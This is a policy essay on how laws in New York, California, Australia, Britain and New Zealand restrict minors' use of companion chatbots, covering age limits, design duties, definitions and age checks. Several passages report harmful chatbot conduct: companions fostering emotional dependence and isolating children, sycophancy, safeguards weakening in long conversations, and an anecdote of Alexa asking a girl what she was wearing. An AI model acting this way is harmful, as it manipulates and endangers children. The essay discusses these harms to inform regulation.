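New York's S9051B restricts companion apps far more than homework assistants. A homework assistant loses almost nothing, since it can explain photosynthesis without claiming to have feelings. A companion app can no longer offer minors most of what it sells, because its "boyfriend" may not claim a romantic relationship with a girl, express affection as a feeling or ask how she is coping after a bad day. The law therefore comes close to excluding users under 18 from dedicated companions, while leaving them free to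 use ChatGPT.

California relies more on procedures and default settings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its new duties begin on 1 July 2027. An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risk to children of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. It must also publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits.

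By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. The memory limit is a good one because a chatbot that forgets what a child confided yesterday is a much weaker substitute for a friend. An operator that believes a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm can either alert a parent whose account is linked or put the child directly in touch with a crisis line. This choice addresses one objection to parental alerts, that some children are in distress because of their parents.

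Adam's Law replaces weaker protections for minors that took effect in California only in January 2026. The earlier rules applied when an operator knew that a user was a minor, and required little more than a disclosure that the chatbot was an AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Because the rules depended on that knowledge, companies had a reason not to find out users' ages. The new law removes that incentive by requiring a company that does not determine ages to treat its adult customers as children.

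California's measure also lets companies avoid the audits, risk assessments and parental controls by identifying minors and excluding them. An operator that does this has to comply only with the age requirement and publish a description of its method. A large company with millions of teenage users may still find it worthwhile to accept the full set of duties. A small companion app whose terms already restrict it to adults, as those of Nomi and Replika do, will probably find exclusion cheaper. Although the measure regulates how chatbots are designed for minors, it is likely to lead much of the companion market to exclude them.

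### Other states and Britain

American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion chatbot laws that states had passed by 1 September, before Adam's Law and S9051B. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring parental controls and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. In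 most states, these protections apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

Connecticut's law is harder to classify. It forbids providers to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Formally, this is a design duty, because a provider whose chatbot cannot do these things may serve minors. But a general language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user keeps prompting it, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to stop serving minors in Connecticut. Whether the law effectively bars minors will depend on how courts interpret "capable".

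Britain's Parliament has given ministers powers that could cover companion chatbots, but has not itself set an age limit for them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a law firm's note, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act added a new section 214A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers require specified internet services to keep out children under a specified age, or to restrict certain features for them through measures such as curfews and time limits. The under-16 ban that British politicians have debated concerns social media. Until ministers make regulations that cover companion apps, the British plans leave those apps open to children.

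A separate British power covers illegal content. In a written answer in June 2026, the government said that the Online Safety Act already required some chatbots to protect children from harmful content, and that it was using the Crime and Policing Act to extend the duties on illegal content to unregulated chatbots (UK Parliament, 2026). A peer had criticised that approach in a debate in March (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She objected that the power failed to address harms to children, and that a family whose child a chatbot had entrapped would have nowhere to turn because the police do not regard a chatbot as a person they can pursue. Her criticism is strongest for companion chatbots, because a character that flatters a lonely 13-year-old until she stops seeing her friends has probably not produced anything illegal.

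### What Australia did about its own chatbots

Australia has chosen not to extend its social media exclusion duty to chatbots. Since 9 March 2026, its chatbot providers have been covered by the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which the technology industry drafted and eSafety registered. The codes regulate content, so a provider must check a user's age before supplying material such as pornography, but a chatbot that does not produce restricted material can still talk to children.

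Content rules leave an important gap for companion chatbots. An app might refuse every request for explicit role-play and still tell a 12-year-old that nobody at school understands her as well as it does. These rules aren't meant to catch that statement, because it isn't pornographic or violent and doesn't encourage self-harm.

The government refused independent MP Kate Chaney's call to extend the under-16 ban to chatbots, but she got a design duty. On 28 October the House of Representatives passed the government's Digital Duty of Care bill, published in draft in September, with her amendment. The amendment adds to the bill's list of harms chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to depend on the chatbot instead of on other people. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the Guardian, reports that the government acted after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised concern about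 people who call a chatbot their best friend. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* says that the amendment does not prohibit children from using AI chatbots.

Both halves of the wording matter because a chatbot can meet one without the other. An adventure game character who is warm towards a 13-year-old simulates intimacy but may do nothing to displace her friends. A homework assistant that a boy uses for four hours a night may foster dependence without simulating intimacy. A companion that tells a boy it missed him and that his friends don't really care about him does both. The second half concerns the effect on a child's other relationships, so it is far harder to prove unless courts read "fosters" to mean that the chatbot's words would tend to have that effect on an ordinary child.

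Parliament passed the bill on 25 November after the government struck a deal with the Greens. *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final law kept the provision on emotional intimacy and children's dependence. Providers must do what is "reasonably practicable" to keep their services safe. This is the test employers face under workplace safety law, except that providers cannot use the cost of a precaution as an excuse. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

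The Greens' deal also gave individuals a right to sue. In September, the law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) still described the proposed duty as a regulatory obligation that only eSafety would enforce. Under the law as passed, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), a person harmed by a breach can claim damages, including for emotional distress, and can ask a court for an injunction or an order to apologise. The claimant must show that the provider failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to the harm. One harmful conversation does not by itself prove a breach, just as one underage account does not prove a breach of section 63D. A child harmed at 12 has until at least her 21st birthday to sue, which is sensible because she may not understand what happened until years later.

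The duty starts twelve months after Royal Assent, so no earlier than late November 2027. The Age-Restricted Material Codes stay in place until then, when the duty replaces them and the rest of Australia's industry codes. Companies that have spent the past two years building systems to comply with the codes will have to adapt those systems to a new law that may not last. The opposition Coalition voted against it, and its leader, Angus Taylor, has said he would repeal it if elected in 2028.

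Ministerial rules will exempt some low-risk services and small businesses. Anika Wells, the communications minister, gave the example of a café's or bookkeeper's website (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The exemption should depend on risk and not on size alone, because a firm with a dozen employees can run companion characters that talk to thousands of children every night.

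### Character.AI's change of approach

Character.AI has tried both approaches voluntarily, and its experience is the closest thing to a test of them on a companion chatbot. After Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over her son's death, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and sensitive content, and later added weekly reports for parents. A design duty would require measures of this kind.

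On 29 October 2025 the company went further, announcing that users under 18 would no longer be able to have open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company attributed the change to questions from regulators and others about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when the content controls worked perfectly.

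That explanation matters because it concerns the relationship itself, and a content filter cannot prevent the harm that comes from the relationship. It is some evidence that a company with more data on teenage companion users than almost anyone else did not want to defend the redesigned product. But the company was also facing lawsuits from several families, including Garcia's. A company in that position might withdraw a product that was safe for most teenagers to avoid liability for harm to the others.

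The company's gradual phase-out is also worth copying. It first limited teenagers to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the allowance over the following weeks. A law that ends children's access to characters they have talked to for a year could allow a similar transition period, with information about where to find help.

### The case for excluding minors

An age limit is easier to check than a standard of behaviour. An investigator can pose as a 14-year-old, try to open an account and see whether the app stops her. To enforce a rule against fostering dependence, she would need to collect conversations, show a pattern in them and argue about what it does to a child. The opposition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, attacked Australia's new digital duty of care for relying on "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could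 cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

Barring minors is easier to enforce than regulating how a chatbot treats them, but by less than it seems. A duty to exclude minors written like section 63D also leads to disputes over whether the provider took reasonable steps. A regulator can also test a chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old in thousands of conversations, whereas it cannot easily recreate what an Instagram feed showed one child. The September draft of Australia's law would have let eSafety use false identities in investigations. New York's list is also much more concrete than the Australian wording, since an investigator can read a transcript and see whether the chatbot claimed to be in love.

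A stronger reason for exclusion is that no company can guarantee how its chatbot will behave over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and companion chatbots are meant for long conversations. Under a design duty, a company would have to control thousands of replies to a lonely teenager who may be trying to get round the controls, whereas excluding minors requires one decision about the user's age.

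Barring minors also makes sense if a legislature thinks that a relationship with a chatbot harms children in itself, however well the company behaves. The evidence for that kind of harm is thin, and a legislature that bars minors for this reason should acknowledge that.

### The case for changing the chatbot

The main weakness of excluding minors is that it does nothing for the children who will get in by lying about their age. It may even make them less safe, because a company that officially has no child users has less reason to make its chatbot safe for children. Sophie Scamps, another independent MP, made a broader version of this argument about social media in *Speaking to the Strengthening Enforcement for Social Media Minimum Age Bill*. She said that tougher enforcement would not fix the underlying problem, which is that too many platforms "remain fundamentally unsafe by design". She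 supported a duty of care as a public health approach that acts before harm occurs.

A ban could miss many children. According to the National Party's fact sheet, which supports a ban, around three in ten Australian children no longer have social media accounts. Many others still do. If an age limit for chatbots worked about as well, most children already using companions would keep using them, with whatever protection the adult version offered.

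An Australian-style limit of 16 also does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds. It would not have covered the teenager in *Raine v. OpenAI*, even if it had applied to ChatGPT. A limit of 18 would have covered him, but the argument from children's immaturity is weaker at that age, and many more young people would lose access. About 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey that the Virginia Division of Legislative Services cites.

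Mistakes in age checks do less harm under a design duty than under an exclusion duty. If a check wrongly puts a 19-year-old's age at 15, a provider under an exclusion duty must lock him out until he proves his age, perhaps by uploading a passport he would rather not share. Under a design duty he can still use the chatbot, but it won't flirt with him. A provider can therefore treat doubtful cases as minors without losing those customers entirely. In an extreme case it can treat everyone as a minor and check nobody, which under an exclusion duty would leave it with no users.

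Age checks are still necessary under a design duty, though its supporters sometimes write as if they weren't. Australia's new law calls for different levels of safety for adults, under-18s and under-16s, and Mallesons points out that a service can provide them only if it can tell those groups apart. A provider that wants to sell romantic companions to adults in New York must check users' ages just as it would under an age limit, but a mistake or a refusal to be checked has milder consequences.

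Ambrose's report opposes banning minors, restricting content and regulating time limits, so Ambrose would reject much of both approaches. The report recommends rules for conversations about suicide and for paid content, and clear definitions with exceptions. The twelve state laws already require suicide protocols, so a legislature persuaded by Ambrose would enact those and leave out most of what New York added in October.

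U.S. courts may treat the two approaches differently. New York's law restricts what a chatbot may tell a child, so if judges decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, the state will have to defend those restrictions as limits on speech. A duty to exclude minors could instead be challenged for burdening adults who must prove their age and minors who want lawful information.

### Using both

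A legislature can do both. New Zealand's bill combines an under-16 account rule with a risk assessment for every user under 18, which covers the 17-year-old who is allowed to use the service and, at least on paper, the 14-year-old who got an account anyway. Australia has done much the same for social media. The September draft of the Digital Duty of Care required platforms to withhold features such as recommender engines and endless feeds from under-16s even when they were not logged in.

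The most defensible approach combines a duty to keep children under 16 off dedicated companion chatbots with a duty to design all chatbots to protect users under 18. Younger children would keep the assistants they use for homework, and the design duty would protect older teenagers, children who got past the age check, and the much larger number of minors who confide in ChatGPT.

Two drafting details would decide whether the combination worked. First, the duty to protect minors should apply to any minor using the service, whether or not its terms allow them. Otherwise an operator could answer a complaint about how its character treated a 14-year-old by saying she should never have had an account. Second, an operator that excludes minors should not escape the other duties just by adopting an age check, as it can in California. It could instead qualify for lighter duties by showing that few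 minors remain on the service, which would give it a reason to keep looking for them after the first check.

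## Which chatbots the duty should cover

A legislature that wants an account rule, a design duty or both has to say which products each one covers. Replacing "social media platform" with "companion chatbot" in section 63D would not specify this, because section 63D relies on a definition in section 63C that depends on how a service's users interact with one another.

### Why the Australian definition does not fit

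A service must meet four tests to count as an age-restricted social media platform. Its sole purpose, or a significant purpose, must be to enable online social interaction between two or more users. It must let users link to or interact with one another, and it must let them post material. The communications minister added the fourth test, which concerns design features, in March 2026.

Since 26 March, a service must also have a "recommender feature" or a "logged-in feature" to be covered, according to a law firm's briefing, *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026). A recommender feature chooses material for a user using information tied to their account, as a "for you" page does. A logged-in feature is an endless feed, a feedback display such as a count of likes, or content that disappears after a time, if users need an account to get at least one of them.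 The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* justifies the choice of features by their effects on young people. For example, it says endless feeds keep them scrolling because there is no end point.

When a girl talks to a character on a companion app, she is the only end-user in the conversation, because the character is part of the service. The app therefore doesn't enable interaction between two people, and she has nobody to link to. She also doesn't post anything, because the Online Safety Act treats material as posted only when it reaches at least one other user. An app that is just a chat window, with no feed or likes, fails all four tests.

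Some companion apps offer more than a chat window. Suppose one lets users publish their characters in a public gallery, where other people can like them and a recommender picks which ones to show. Its users now post and interact, and eSafety could argue that sharing characters is a significant purpose of the app. But the law would then apply because of the gallery, which worries parents less than the chats do, and the operator could escape it by closing the gallery while children went on talking to the same characters.

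Australia's exclusions are also a poor fit for companion chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules, 2025 enters into force* lists exclusions for services whose primary purpose is messaging, calling, gaming, product reviews, professional networking, education or health. These are sensible for social media, but a companion app could present itself as a role-playing game or a wellbeing coach, so a legislature that copied the list would give such apps a defence.

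If an Australian government changed its mind and decided to cover chatbots, it would do better to amend the Act than to rely on the minister's power to name individual services. The Act lets the minister name an electronic service in the rules, even if it doesn't meet the four tests, where this is reasonably necessary to minimise harm to under-16s. But according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*, the stated object of Part 4A is to reduce the risk of harm "from certain kinds of social media platforms". A chatbot company would argue that the minister cannot use the power on a product that isn't social media.

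Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. According to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson told ministers that Ofcom, the regulator, covers only user-to-user and search services. The spokesperson said this leaves out one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occur. The minister replied that the government had commissioned further work on this. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects that covering chatbots would require tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive.

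### Four ways to define the target

New Zealand's bill defines services by their purpose. According to MinterEllison's summary, it would cover AI companion services "designed primarily to simulate a social, emotional, or personal relationship with a user". New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Online Safety Policy* calls them "social AI companion platforms". Most companies can tell at once whether a definition like this applies to them, and it doesn't cover the big assistants.

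The word "primarily" is the weak point. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companion characters to Grok, its general assistant. If "primarily" describes the whole service, the duty would not cover those characters, because most people use Grok for other things. A companion maker could also try to avoid the duty by selling its product as interactive fiction. Australia's phrase "a significant purpose" would work better, because companionship can be a significant purpose of a service without being its primary one.

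New York's S9051B applies to particular features. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* describes restrictions on features "that may encourage harmful emotional dependence", such as professing feelings or claiming a relationship with a child. The advantage of this approach is that it covers any product with those features. A company can take its product out of the law's scope by removing them, which is usually what the legislature wanted.

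Australia's design-feature test works in much the same way, but a chatbot law should not copy all of it. Gascoyne and colleagues explain that a feature counts even if the company switches it off by default or lets users disable it. This is reasonable for an endless feed, which exists only because programmers built it. But a chatbot can play a devoted boyfriend at a user's request, even though nobody built a boyfriend feature. If availability alone were enough, almost every general-purpose chatbot would have the feature unless its maker had trained it to refuse. The Australian rule would also count a romantic mode offered only to adults whose age the company had verified. A chatbot law should count a feature only if the company built or promotes it and a minor can reach it.

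Several American states define the chatbots they cover by capability. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Most of the other companion laws are narrower, and apply to bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The broad wording is very hard to evade, because coverage does not depend on what a company says its product is for. It also covers nearly every chatbot, so the exemptions largely determine which bots are regulated. All five states exempt bots used for business purposes or for narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. When the user is a minor, Connecticut adds its stricter test of what the chatbot "is capable of" doing.

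Australia's new duty of care law is based on what a chatbot does. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reports that the House amendment targets a chatbot that "simulates emotional intimacy" and leads a child to rely on it instead of on people. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the law applies to social media, gaming, app and AI chatbot providers. The same wording covers a companion app and a search assistant that starts flattering a lonely child, so nobody has to decide whether a product is a companion.

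A test based on conduct cannot support a rule about accounts, however, because a provider has to decide whether to let a child open an account before there has been any conversation to judge.

British ministers could instead name the services in regulations, using the power that Stephenson Harwood describes. A list gives companies certainty, but a new app remains outside the law until a minister adds it.

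### Eight hard cases

None of the four definitions is in force yet, so no court has applied them. The table gives the most natural reading of each one. "Yes" means the law or bill would apply to the product, regardless of what it requires.

| Product | Purpose (New Zealand bill) | Features (New York) | Capability (five US states) | Conduct (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
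| General-purpose chatbot used as a confidant | No; the bill excludes it | Only if it has a listed feature, such as professing feelings | Yes | Only if it simulates intimacy and fosters dependence |
| Character bot inside a social network | Unclear for the bot, yes for the network | Yes, if it claims feelings or a relationship | Yes | Depends on what it says |
| Game character | No, if play is the main purpose | Yes, if it claims feelings or a relationship | Usually exempt if it keeps to the game | Depends on what it says |
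| Talking toy | Yes, if its main purpose is to be a friend | Yes, if it tells the child it loves her | Yes | Depends on what it says |
| Homework tutor | No | Very unlikely | Yes, unless the exception for narrow functions applies | Unlikely |
| Customer-service bot | No | Very unlikely | No; exempt as a business use | Very unlikely |
| Open-weight model run at home | No operator | No operator | Probably no provider | No provider for the chat itself |

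The romance app and the customer-service bot are easy to classify under every definition. The definitions differ most on the confidant, which is also the most important case because the teenager in *Raine v. OpenAI* was using ChatGPT. New Zealand's bill would exclude that kind of conversation. The five states' definitions would include it, but they would also include harmless conversations, such as those about algebra. Australia's wording comes closest to covering only the troubling conversations, but under it they can be identified only after they have begun.

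A law needs to say whether "service" means a whole product or a part of it, because a companion chatbot can be built into a larger product. New Zealand's bill would keep under-16s away from a companion inside a social network by keeping them off the network. But it excludes WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger as services for person-to-person messages, and a messaging app can include a companion as a contact. If "service" means the whole messaging app, a 12-year-old can talk to the companion without anyone breaching the rule.

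Roblox offers a possible model for games. eSafety regards it as mainly a gaming service, so the account rule does not apply to it, but Gascoyne and colleagues report that Roblox agreed in September 2025 to switch off direct chat by default until a user had completed age estimation. Children kept their accounts and games and lost only that feature. A legislature could likewise require an age check before a romantic character's open-ended chat and leave the rest of the game alone. Characters that can talk only about a narrow topic, such as a shopkeeper who discusses swords, should need no check.

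An age limit fits talking toys poorly because they are made for children. Setting a limit of 16 on a doll for six-year-olds would effectively ban the doll. Some lawmakers may well want that, given how little a six-year-old understands about what is talking to her, but they should decide it openly rather than ban such toys by accident through a definition written for phone apps. If they don't want a ban, a design duty that strictly limits what the toy may say and remember would fit better.

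### When the child has no account

Section 63D aims to stop children from having accounts. This roughly suits social media, where the features that worry the government mostly depend on being logged in. With chatbots, the concern is the conversation itself, and some chatbots are open to anyone who visits a web page. A 13-year-old could confide in one for hours without ever having an account.

Accounts still matter for companions because they usually hold the memory of earlier conversations. But a company can keep that memory without an account, by storing the history on the phone or recognising the device. If the law mentioned only accounts, an operator could drop its sign-up page and still offer children a companion that remembers them. The rule should therefore cover accounts and any other way a service recognises a returning user. It would still not cover an anonymous question to an assistant.

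Households also share devices. In the House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer read out a parent's Reddit post about the family's Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The parent had plugged it in for help with cooking, and her daughter asked if she could tell it a story. Partway through, Alexa asked what the girl was wearing and whether it could see her pants. An anonymous post is weak evidence that this happened, but shared devices like this are common. The peer cited estimates that between a third and two-thirds of British households own an Alexa.

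Removing children's accounts would not help when a child talks to a chatbot through the family's kitchen speaker, because a parent holds the account. eSafety looks at who really holds an account, which helps when a parent has signed up on a teenager's behalf but not when the whole family uses one speaker. Many toys would raise the same problem, since a parent sets up the toy through an app and the child never logs in. A design duty can cover these devices if it protects children who use a product whether or not they have an account, as New Zealand's risk assessments would.

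### Who owes the duty

One company runs Facebook's accounts, feed and rules, but a chatbot may involve several companies. For example, a start-up might create a character, run it on a language model rented from a large AI developer, and distribute the app through a phone's app store. If a 13-year-old downloaded the app and started talking to the character, any of the three companies could have done something to stop her.

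Although the model developer has the most influence over how the character writes, it knows the least about who is reading. It receives text from the start-up's servers, usually without a name or birth date, and could not check the girl's age without building a direct relationship with the users of every company that rents its model. It can require those companies to follow rules on minors and cut off any that don't.

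The app's operator is the natural party to bear the main duty, because it designed the character, chose how to advertise it and decided what it would remember. California takes this approach. A California Legislature analysis of SB 1119 defines operators as "those who make a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". This wording is a little loose, since an app store also makes a chatbot available in the everyday sense.

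New Zealand's wording is better for products run by more than one company. Its bill defines an operator as anyone who directly or indirectly manages or controls the platform's operations in New Zealand, alone or with others, and it would let the Secretary of Internal Affairs designate further operators. If a messaging company and a start-up jointly ran a companion inside the messaging app, both could owe the duty, and neither could avoid it by blaming the other.

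App stores appeal to lawmakers because there are few of them, and one check there could serve thousands of apps. SB 1119 already ties its age checks to California's Digital Age Assurance Act, under which operating systems and app stores pass on a signal about the user's age. But app stores have no access to the conversations, and users can reach a companion on a website without going through a store. App stores are better used as a source of age information and as a backstop. New Zealand's bill uses them as a backstop and would let courts order app stores and internet providers to block a platform that ignored the law.

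Australia's approach is broader. According to Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, the September draft would make services including app distribution, hosting and AI generation responsible for a safe environment, as far as reasonably practicable. Each company would be responsible for the risks it can reduce. The draft would also let eSafety order app stores to remove apps used mainly to generate fake nude images, and extending that power to companion apps that persistently admit children would be a modest change. Under a shared duty, however, three companies may each assume that another is checking ages, so an account rule should name the operator as the one that must check.

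An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may have no operator for the duty to apply to. A 15-year-old who runs one on a gaming computer has no provider, account or subscription. Lawmakers could require download sites to check ages, but this would burden researchers and hobbyists, and copies would still circulate. The gap is probably small now, because far fewer teenagers can set up a model than can install an app, but it will grow as software makes setup easier. If a company packages a downloadable model with ready-made characters and sells it as a companion, the law should treat that company as the operator, even though the conversations never leave the customer's computer.

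### Too wide or too narrow

The drawbacks of covering too many chatbots depend on which duty applies. An account rule that used the five states' capability definition would take general assistants away from a large share of teenagers and make adults prove their age to ask for a recipe. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, nearly ten times as many had used an assistant as had used a companion. A wide definition would cause much less trouble under the design duty, although a small tutoring company would still have to read the law and keep records.

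Covering too few chatbots pushes children toward the ones left out. MinterEllison lists migration to services outside the bill's scope among the risks for New Zealand, and the risk is probably greater for companions than for social media. A girl who moves to an obscure social network finds none of her friends there, so she has less reason to switch. She can use an obscure companion app alone, and by pasting in a description of her old character, she can carry on more or less where she left off. Because a companion doesn't depend on a child's friends, a parent can refuse it without isolating the child, but the child can also replace it easily.

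A minor blocked from a companion app might switch to a general-purpose assistant from a large company with stronger safeguards. That would be an improvement on many companion apps, but it would not remove the risk. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, in an article that Kate Chaney reproduces in summary, describes a companion as a mirror that agrees with users as their ideas grow more delusional, and general-purpose chatbots can also be sycophantic. The minor might instead find a small foreign app with no filters. The law would ideally cover such an app from the day it opened, which is a strong argument against relying on a list of named apps.

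The two duties therefore need different definitions. For the account rule, a workable definition would cover any service, or distinct part of a service, with a significant purpose of simulating a social, emotional or romantic relationship between the user and an AI system. The words "distinct part" would let a regulator restrict the companion characters in an assistant like Grok without closing the assistant to every 14-year-old. Courts should judge purpose from evidence such as advertisements, the company's instructions to the model, and the metrics it uses to measure success. A label such as "wellness" or "interactive fiction" should not be decisive.

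The design duty should start from the broad American wording and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation with a minor. Its exceptions should depend on what the product can do. A bot that can discuss only parcel deliveries should be exempt, but a bank's assistant that will also discuss a customer's loneliness should not, even though both are business tools. The Australian test of conduct could then identify the behaviour to prevent.

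The phrase "a significant purpose" would leave some cases uncertain. A company that advertised its general-purpose assistant as a friend might bring the whole product under the account rule, which would be fair. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing their view of the best-known products, as eSafety did for ten social media platforms, while other providers assess themselves. Gascoyne and colleagues advise Australian services to repeat that assessment when they add features or see user engagement change. A chatbot provider should also repeat it when it replaces the underlying model or gives the chatbot a new personality, since either change can turn an assistant into a companion even if the rest of the app stays the same.

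## Wording the duty: reasonable steps or a named method

A legislature must decide how hard the operators of the companion services it covers have to try to keep children out. Section 63D requires "reasonable steps" and leaves the detail to eSafety's guidance and, if a case gets that far, to a court. A drafter could instead name a method, such as an identity check, or set an accuracy standard that any method must meet.

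### What eSafety expects of platforms

eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* summarises the guidance of 16 September 2025. Platforms should find the underage accounts they already have and remove them with care and a clear explanation. They should stop a child who has lost an account from simply opening another, and give users a way to challenge a mistake. They should also combine several ways of checking age, monitor how well the combination works, and keep improving it.

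eSafety calls this combination a "waterfall". A platform starts with the least intrusive evidence and asks for more only while it remains in doubt. A typed birth date can be part of the evidence but is never enough alone.

Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages* reported that platforms need "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age, but that the guidance sets no legally enforceable standard for accuracy. Platforms do have to keep evidence of what they did, and the law firm Bird & Bird tells them in *“Reasonable Steps” under Part 4A of the Online Safety Act 2021 (Cth)* that they must be able to demonstrate their reasonable steps. eSafety wants those records to describe systems and processes, and does not expect platforms to keep personal information from individual checks.

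The guidance also warns that verifying every user may be unreasonable, but it does not forbid it. In its March 2026 report, eSafety's examples of good practice included platforms that were not confident in their own age inference, so they logged out all their Australian users and required an outside age check before letting them back in. Whether universal checks are reasonable therefore depends on what a provider already knows. A companion app that opened last month has almost no information about its users, so checking each of them at sign-up would probably be reasonable, but the same demand would be excessive for someone who has had a Facebook account for 15 years.

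The March report is more useful to a drafter than the original guidance because it gives examples of steps that fell short. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same age check, though the recommended maximum is five. Some asked a suspected child to repeat a method he had already passed. eSafety gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old whose face scan comes back as 16 or over. His father reports him, and the platform agrees that he may be underage and asks for another check. Jo chooses the face scan again and keeps his account. The guidance calls for a stronger method at that point, such as a check through a bank or an identity document.

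Reports from parents often had no effect. Some platforms required proof, such as a lawyer's letter, that the person reporting was the child's parent, but did not require the same proof from someone vouching that a child was 16. On others, the reporting page mentioned only children under 13. The better platforms accepted a report from anyone and treated it as a reason to check the account holder's age.

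eSafety does not want platforms to move a removed child's account to another of their services unless the user opts in. This minor point in its guidance would matter more for chatbots, because a company might be tempted to transfer a 14-year-old, along with everything she has confided over a year, from its companion app to a "teen" product. Having that history would make it very easy to keep her as a customer.

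### The Act's limits on identity documents and data

Parliament did not prescribe a method but restricted what platforms may collect. Under section 63DB of the Act, a provider may collect "government-issued identification material" to comply with the age rule, or use an accredited service under Australia's Digital ID scheme, only if it also offers alternatives that are "reasonable in the circumstances".

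This limit came from a late amendment. According to iTnews' *Gov clarifies identity checks for social media as law is passed*, how platforms would check age was a key issue going into the final debate, after which the Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 19. In its explanatory memorandum, the government promised that "no Australian will be forced to use government identification (including Digital ID)". That promise is hardest to keep for a 16-year-old who has no bank account and whose face scans keep estimating her age as 15. Her passport may be the only practical way left to prove her age, and section 63DB does not make clear whether alternatives are reasonable if they work for most people but not for her.

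Section 63DA lets the minister make rules banning platforms from collecting particular kinds of information, after taking advice from eSafety and the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy law. If a ban left a platform with no reasonable step to take, the age duty would not apply to it. In its summary of the scheme, updated in July 2026, eSafety still says the minister may make such rules. A similar power in a chatbot law could let the minister stop companies from searching users' conversations about illness or sexuality for clues to their age.

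Collecting forbidden information, or demanding identity documents without offering an alternative, carries the same maximum penalty as failing to keep children out. This is sensible, because a company that could be fined only for letting children in would have reason to ask everyone for a passport.

Section 63F restricts what a company may do with personal information it has collected for an age check. The company may use the information to decide whether someone is under 16. Any other use requires the person's consent or must fall under certain exceptions in privacy law, such as a court order. Consent must be "voluntary", "informed", "current", "specific" and "unambiguous", and easy to withdraw. Once the data has served its purpose, the company "must destroy the information", and anyone whose data it keeps or misuses can complain under the Privacy Act.

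These rules suit a selfie, which a platform collects for one purpose and can delete a minute later, but they suit a chatbot conversation less well. If a companion app collects conversations so that its characters can reply, and months later analyses them for signs of age, section 63F may not apply, because the app did not collect them to check anyone's age. If the app states from the outset that it collects them for both purposes, section 63F does apply, but the company need not destroy them until it has finished with both, which never happens while its characters use them to remember users. A chatbot law should therefore deal separately with the conclusion the company draws, such as a label marking a user as probably 14.

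### How other laws word the age check

| Law or bill | What the age check must achieve | Limits on method and data |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: Minimum Age Act | Reasonable steps; no accuracy standard | Identity documents cannot be the only route; destroy data after use |
| Australia: Age-Restricted Material Codes | Accurate, robust, fair and reliable | Comply with privacy law |
| New Zealand: Online Safety Bill | Reasonable steps | Formal identity checks cannot be the only route |
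| New York: S9051B | Establish that a user is an adult before offering the listed features | Several methods, one without government ID; delete data afterwards |
| California: SB 1119 | Determine age, or give every user the minors' protections | Can draw on age signals from app stores and operating systems |
| United States: GUARD Act, as introduced | Verify age reliably and accurately | Government ID or another commercially reasonable method; a birth date does not count |
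| Britain: Online Safety Act | "Highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child | Self-declaration does not count |

None of these laws requires one particular technology. The American laws and bill differ most on what to do when a user's age remains unknown. In New York and California, the operator can treat that person as a minor, so neither law needs to specify exactly how accurate a check must be. A legislature that wants to keep children off a service altogether can't use this fallback, so its law has to specify how good the check must be.

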